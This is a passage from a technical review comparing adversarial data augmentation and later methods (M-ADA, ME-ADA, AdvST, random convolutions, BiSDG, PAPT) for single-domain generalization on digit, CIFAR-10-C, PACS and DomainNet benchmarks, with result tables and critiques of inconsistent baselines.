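Later experiments also found that ADA improved performance on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN, but the gains differed in size from those first reported. On USPS, ADA hurt performance in the original experiments but produced gains in later ones. Those gains are within the noise, so ADA probably makes little difference there.

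Volpi and Murino found the smallest gains overall, and only the one on SVHN clearly exceeds the variation between runs. They used the same type of small network as in 2018, but with all of MNIST, a higher learning rate and a million updates for ERM. With these changes, ERM alone reached 36.5 per cent on SVHN, 47.7 on SYN and 81.2 on USPS, higher in each case than any ADA setting achieved in 2018.

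Longer training and more data probably shrink ADA's advantage, at least on digits. This is an inference from four comparisons, none of which varied training length alone. Qiao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used 10,000 training images, yet the gains they found on SVHN and MNIST-M differ by a factor of two or more. Differences in implementation therefore matter too.

### Re-running the street scenes and testing on corrupted images

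The street-scene gains also shrank when Qiao and colleagues trained on Highway in three conditions. The average gains were 1.0 point for Dawn, 1.4 for Fog and 1.8 for Spring, compared with 6.1, 4.7 and 7.3 in 2018. Their ERM baseline was much stronger than in 2018 for Fog, at 27.2, and for Spring, at 35.0.

A stronger baseline can't be the whole explanation, because for Dawn it was only 2.4 points higher than in 2018, yet the gain still fell by five points. After training on Highway at dawn, ERM's scores ranged from 10.7 to 22.0 in 2018, while Qiao and colleagues obtained scores from 0.9 to 52.8. Such a large difference suggests that the data, the network or the scoring also changed. The training schedules can't be compared, because Qiao and colleagues trained for 50 passes over the 900 images, but Volpi and colleagues did not state the length of their final training phase.

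Tests on corrupted photographs provide the best evidence that ADA can still help after long training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to its test images at five levels of severity. Zhao and colleagues trained four types of network on clean images for 100 or 200 passes through the training data, with random flips and crops. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 71.0 per cent with standard training and 75.1 per cent with ADA. The gain ranged from 0.5 points for DenseNet to 6.6 for WideResNet. On the 100-class version of the test, ADA raised average accuracy from 44.4 to 48.6 per cent.

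Qiao and colleagues found a smaller gain with a different WideResNet, about 1.8 points averaged over the five severity levels. At the highest severity, the effect depended on the type of corruption. ADA raised accuracy on pixelated images from 41.1 to 53.3 per cent and on frosted ones from 61.6 to 69.9, but lowered it on images with impulse noise from 25.7 to 22.3. Developers who expect a particular type of corruption can't assume they will get the average gain.

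Zhao and colleagues also tried ADA on PACS, training on three of its four styles and testing on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 69.9 per cent, compared with a previously published 68.7 for ordinary training on the pooled images. ADA did 3.8 points better on sketches and 3.7 on cartoons, but 3.4 points worse on photographs. The network had been pretrained on photographs, so worst-case training may again have traded accuracy on familiar images for accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

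## How later methods changed or replaced the adversarial step

ADA alters individual pixels and rewards only a higher loss. Later researchers added other rewards, replaced pixel changes with whole-image changes such as recolouring and rotation, or dropped the adversarial search. Scores on the digit test sets rose most with whole-image changes.

### Pushing examples further from the source

Qiao and colleagues thought that ADA's examples stayed too close to the source, so their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for leaving it. They first train an autoencoder on the source images. This network compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code, and it does badly on unfamiliar kinds of image. They then freeze the autoencoder and use gradient ascent to find images that maximize

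loss − α × feature distance + β × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error pushes an image away from the source in pixel space, while the feature distance keeps it close in feature space. A candidate distribution in the worst-case objective must lie within ρ of the source in feature space and at least η away in pixel space. A recoloured digit, for example, is supposed to meet both conditions. Using the reconstruction error increased the Wasserstein distance between the source and generated images from 0.032 to 0.078.

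M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the generated images, by using meta-learning. For each update, it takes a trial gradient step on source images and measures the loss of the resulting weights on the generated images. It then updates the original weights to reduce both this loss and the ordinary source loss. This favours steps on the source that also reduce the loss on the generated domains.

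Averaged over the four unseen digit sets, M-ADA reached 59.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.6 for ADA and 49.3 for ERM. Removing the outward push lowered M-ADA's accuracy by 4.1 points, to just above ADA's. Removing the meta-learning lowered it by 0.9 points, and removing the feature constraint by 0.8. The small effect of the feature constraint casts some doubt on the value of measuring distance in features, which was ADA's main departure from the method of Sinha and colleagues. A difference of 0.8 points could be noise, but an effect this small fits the 2018 finding that accuracy hardly depended on γ.

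On corrupted photographs, the push explains less of M-ADA's gain over ADA, about half. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, ADA scored 58.3 per cent, M-ADA without the push scored 61.9, and the full M-ADA scored 65.6. On street scenes, M-ADA beat ADA by 2.7 points after training on Highway at dawn, but only by about half a point after training in fog or spring.

Zhao and colleagues' method, ME-ADA, rewards uncertain predictions by adding β times the entropy of the network's prediction, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, to ADA's ascent objective. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

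They present this term as a way to produce larger shifts, but it can also make a shift smaller. In the earlier one-feature example, the training image is at z = 1 and the class boundary at z = 0. With β = 10, the value used for digits, and the same distance penalty as before, adding the term moves the worst-case z from 0.66 to 0.15 at γ = 1 and from −9.0 to −0.17 at γ = 0.1. In the second case, the new example is now just past the boundary instead of far inside the wrong class, so its original label is easier to justify.

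The theoretical justification for the term is weaker than its empirical results. Zhao and colleagues wanted images that the network cannot compress well, and showed that the entropy of the predicted labels is a lower bound on the relevant quantity. That entropy measures how varied the labels are across the whole data set, but the algorithm averages the entropy of each image's own class probabilities. If a network classified every image with certainty and used all ten classes equally often, the entropy across the data set would be at its maximum, while the average entropy per image would be zero.

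ME-ADA's entropy term raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.1 per cent for ADA to 80.5, and on CIFAR-100-C from 48.6 to 52.3. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and needs no adversarial search, also beat ADA on CIFAR-10-C, with 76.5 per cent. ME-ADA improved on standard training most for glass blur and noise, but did slightly worse than standard training on fog, brightness and contrast. This suggests that pixel-level ascent prepares a network better for fine-grained disturbances than for changes to the whole image.

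ASR-Norm, a 2021 method by Xinjie Fan and colleagues, keeps adversarial examples and changes the network's normalization layers so that they adapt to inputs from different domains. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding ASR-Norm to RSC, another generalization method, raised accuracy on PACS from 61.8 to 68.1 per cent.

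### Searching over image transformations

Volpi and Murino also used their search over chains of three image changes to train models, in place of ADA's search over pixels. Each change is one of 211 combinations of an operation and a strength, so there are about 9.4 million possible chains. Training starts with unaltered images. After every 10,000 updates, the procedure searches for the chain that most reduces the model's accuracy on 1,000 training images and adds it to a list. From then on, each training image receives a chain drawn at random from the list. The search runs 100 times in all.

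The search needs no gradients, and it applies the same chain of operations to every image instead of finding a separate perturbation for each. It also uses no feature distance, so images keep their content only because the researchers chose operations that seldom destroy it. They left an explicit constraint to future work.

They compared two versions of the search with a simpler method that draws chains at random from the full set throughout training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the evolutionary search in the last column.

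| Test set | ERM | ADA | Random chains | Searched chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36.5 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 48.9 |
| MNIST-M | 59.0 | 59.5 | 75.1 | 81.6 |
| SYN | 47.7 | 48.2 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| USPS | 81.2 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 |

On MNIST-M and SYN, random chains of transformations gained 12 points or more over ADA, so most of the improvement came from the transformations themselves. On SVHN, random chains did no better than ADA, and the search added nine points. Searching for the worst case therefore still helps when the candidates are large changes that preserve the content. But the searched chains are also harsher on average than random ones. A comparison with a fixed list of harsh chains would have shown whether training benefits from targeting the current model's weaknesses or simply from stronger transformations.

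A method that combines these transformations with ADA's objective comes from Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*. They build chains of up to three operations from 12 standard ones, such as rotation and translation, and treat the strengths as adjustable parameters ω. If τ(x; ω) is the transformed image and g gives its features, training solves

minimize over θ: the average of max over ω { ℓ(θ; τ(x; ω), y) − λ ‖g(τ(x; ω)) − g(x)‖² }

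The average covers both the training images and the chains. For each image, the algorithm picks a chain at random and adjusts the chain's parameters by gradient ascent, using derivatives of every pixel with respect to each parameter from a differentiable image library that provides the operations. ADA's ascent can change all 3,072 values of a small colour image independently, whereas AdvST's can rotate the image further or change its colours but cannot add an arbitrary pattern of noise.

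Zheng and colleagues proved a counterpart of ADA's Lemma 1, in which the worst-case problem again separates into one search per image. The set of candidate distributions is much smaller than ADA's because it contains only those that the chosen transformations can produce. AdvST also generates new examples in every epoch and keeps only those from the last two to five rounds. This avoids ADA's problem of training to the end on images that were hard for an early, poorly trained network.

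AdvST averaged 80.1 per cent on the four digit datasets. Its ablation used a variant with an entropy term in the search. Without transformations or extra loss terms, this variant scored 59.3. Adding the transformations raised the score to 77.0, and adding two loss terms raised it to 80.0. The ablation adds the transformations and the search over their parameters together, so it does not show how much the search contributes. RandAugment, which applies random standard transformations, scored 66.4 in the same paper, but it differs from AdvST in more than the lack of a search.

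On USPS, where ADA made little difference, AdvST reached 94.8 per cent. Its geometric operations change the shapes of digits directly, so the result supports the suspicion that ADA lacked the right kind of perturbation. d-SNE takes a different approach, pulling images of the same class together in feature space and pushing other classes apart. In the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, it also did well on USPS, at 93.2 per cent, but scored below ERM on SVHN.

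### Random filters instead of a search

In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) train on images filtered by convolutions with random weights, keeping the original labels. A convolution makes each output pixel a weighted sum of the input pixels around it, with the same weights across the whole image. The filter is a square 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and each draw of weights produces a different texture. Shapes much larger than the filter survive, because neighbouring patches that looked alike before filtering still look alike afterwards. A one-pixel filter recolours the image at random.

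One variant uses the filtered images alongside the originals, and a second blends each original with its filtered version. Both penalize the network for giving different predictions to three filtered copies of the same image. The first variant averaged 72.0 per cent on the four digit sets, and the second averaged 72.9. Adding a set of standard transformations to the second raised its average to 74.6.

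Much simpler changes also did well. Applying single-pixel filters to only a tenth of the training images raised the average from 53.5 to 69.2 per cent. A fixed band-pass filter, which emphasizes edges and uses no randomness or search, reached 63.6. These results suggest that much of the difficulty with MNIST came from the network's reliance on one colour scheme, which ADA's gradient search did little to reduce.

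In the same table, ADA scores 54.6 per cent, only one point above ordinary training (ERM). This comparison is misleading because the ADA score matches the one reported by Qiao and colleagues, whose ERM baseline was 49.3, about four points lower than that of Xu, Liu and colleagues. If ADA's full gain of 5.3 points carried over to the stronger baseline, ADA would score about 58.8, still below the band-pass filter. Xu, Liu and colleagues chose the proportion of filtered images by accuracy on the test domains, so their own scores are somewhat optimistic.

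Random convolutions also scale to larger problems. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, classified 10.3 per cent of a set of sketches correctly with standard training and 18.1 per cent with random convolutions. However, the method can lower accuracy when texture is useful. On PACS, with a network pretrained on photographs and then trained on three image styles, the blended variant with the consistency penalty raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3 to 72.0 per cent but lowered it on photographs from 86.8 to 81.8 per cent.

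### Digit and PACS comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, published in April 2026, has the highest average accuracy on digits among these methods. Its method, BiSDG, makes five altered versions of the source data, each with a fixed group of three transformations. A second network, the prompt encoder, takes a batch of images and outputs a scale and a shift for each feature, which adjust the classifier to the style of the batch. The classifier learns from the source images, while the encoder learns to reduce the classifier's loss on the altered versions.

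The paper describes ADA as an iterative way to generate hard examples from fictitious target domains. BiSDG generates its domains without adversarial search but keeps a small worst-case search in the classifier's training. For each image, a penalty measures the largest change in prediction that a pixel perturbation of limited size can cause. Removing the penalty lowered the digit average from 82.7 to 79.2 per cent. BiSDG's prompt encoder complicates the comparison with ADA. If it processes whole batches at test time, as its design implies, each prediction draws on several unlabelled target images, whereas an ADA model classifies each image separately.

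Digit averages from different papers also depend on the baselines. The table sets each method's average beside the ERM average in the same paper.

| Method | Source | Average | ERM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Qiao and colleagues | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| ME-ADA | Zhao and colleagues | 58.7 | 52.9 |
| M-ADA | Qiao and colleagues | 59.5 | 49.3 |
| Searched chains | Volpi and Murino | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Random convolutions, blended | Xu, Liu and colleagues | 72.9 | 53.5 |
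| AdvST | Zheng and colleagues | 80.1 | 49.3 |
| BiSDG | *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* | 82.7 | 49.3 |

The last two papers report the same ERM and ADA scores as Qiao and colleagues, so those scores were probably copied. Volpi and Murino trained on all of MNIST, while the others used 10,000 images. These differences make rankings of methods with similar scores unreliable, but are far too small to explain the 25-point gap between ADA and AdvST.

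PACS is a harder test with larger images. It has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles. In the single-domain version, a model trains on one style and is tested on the other three, and the overall score averages the results for all four training styles. The next table comes from *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). All the models are ResNet-18 networks, and the scores are accuracies in per cent.

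| Method | Trained on photographs | Trained on sketches | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.9 | 41.2 | 57.8 |
| ME-ADA | 46.2 | 46.3 | 60.2 |
| ADA | 52.4 | 43.7 | 61.1 |
| Random convolutions | 55.4 | 46.8 | 62.7 |
| AdvST | 62.5 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| LEAwareSGD | 65.1 | 57.8 | 69.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' LEAwareSGD uses AdvST's training images and changes only the learning rate. It estimates the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a tiny change to the weights would grow or shrink over training, and lowers the learning rate whenever the exponent rises. It beat AdvST by 2.4 points with all the training data and by 9.5 points with a tenth of it. The same rule added only 0.5 points to ADA on PACS, but 5.2 on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles.

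The ADA scores in this comparison are inconsistent. For training on photographs, Zhang and colleagues report 52.4 per cent in their main table and 40.7 in another, while Zheng and colleagues report 37.8. For training on sketches, the two tables by Zhang and colleagues give 43.7 and 60.4. The averages of 61.1 and 61.6 are close only because these differences nearly cancel out. The authors do not say in the main text which baselines they re-ran, but they measured ADA's training time at 2.1 hours, compared with 1.9 for AdvST. ADA's gain of 3.3 points over ERM is therefore uncertain, but AdvST scores higher than ADA in both papers.

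The methods score closer together on DomainNet, where the shift is even harder. It has 345 classes, and models train on real images and are tested on paintings, clip art, infographics and two kinds of drawing. In the table by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training (ERM) scored 23.8 per cent, ADA 24.3, AdvST 27.2 and LEAwareSGD 28.2. BiSDG reached 28.3 in its own paper, so eight years after ADA, the best of these methods was less than five points above ordinary training.

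### Training images from a pretrained generator

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (June 2026) generate training images with a text-to-image diffusion model instead of altering the source images. They acknowledge that adversarial augmentation can be highly effective, but argue that it cannot cover styles far from the source. Their method, PAPT, first learns a prompt for each class from the source images. Each prompt is a list of numbers that replaces a word in the diffusion model's input, so it can describe things that have no convenient name.

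PAPT then learns prompts for styles. It starts with a few named styles, such as watercolour and oil painting, and searches for a new style prompt whose images look unlike all the styles collected so far but still match their class. It adds this prompt to the collection and repeats the search. The search is still adversarial, but it looks for images that differ from known styles, whereas ADA looks for images that raise the classifier's loss.

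PAPT averaged 72.7 per cent on PACS with a ResNet-18 classifier. An ablation shows where the improvement came from:

| Training data | PACS average |
|---|---|
| Source images only | 46.6 |
| Plus generated images from a plain class description | 58.8 |
| Plus learned class prompts and named styles | 66.3 |
| Plus one adversarial style prompt | 70.2 |
| Plus further style prompts | 72.7 |

The adversarial prompts account for 6.4 of the 26.1 points. Most of the rest comes from what the generator had already learned about how the objects look. This is clearest for a classifier trained on sketches, whose accuracy rose from 27.5 to 66.9 per cent when it was also trained on images generated from the description "a photo of a" plus the class name. Photographs are one of the three test styles, so the generator supplied images much like those in a supposedly unseen domain.

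PAPT's score is also hard to compare with LEAwareSGD's 69.5. Xu, Cheng and colleagues omit ADA from their table and report 49.3 per cent for ERM, 8.5 points below Zhang and colleagues' figure. After training on paintings, PAPT scored 69.8, slightly less than the 70.5 that Zhang and colleagues report for ERM alone.

PAPT's pretrained generator changes the problem as well as the scores, because it has learned from a huge range of images and styles. PACS models also draw on more than one source when they start from a pretrained network, but to a much smaller extent. The generator's broad training is a practical advantage for common objects, but developers would have less reason to expect useful images of a specialized kind of medical scan that is rare in the generator's training data.
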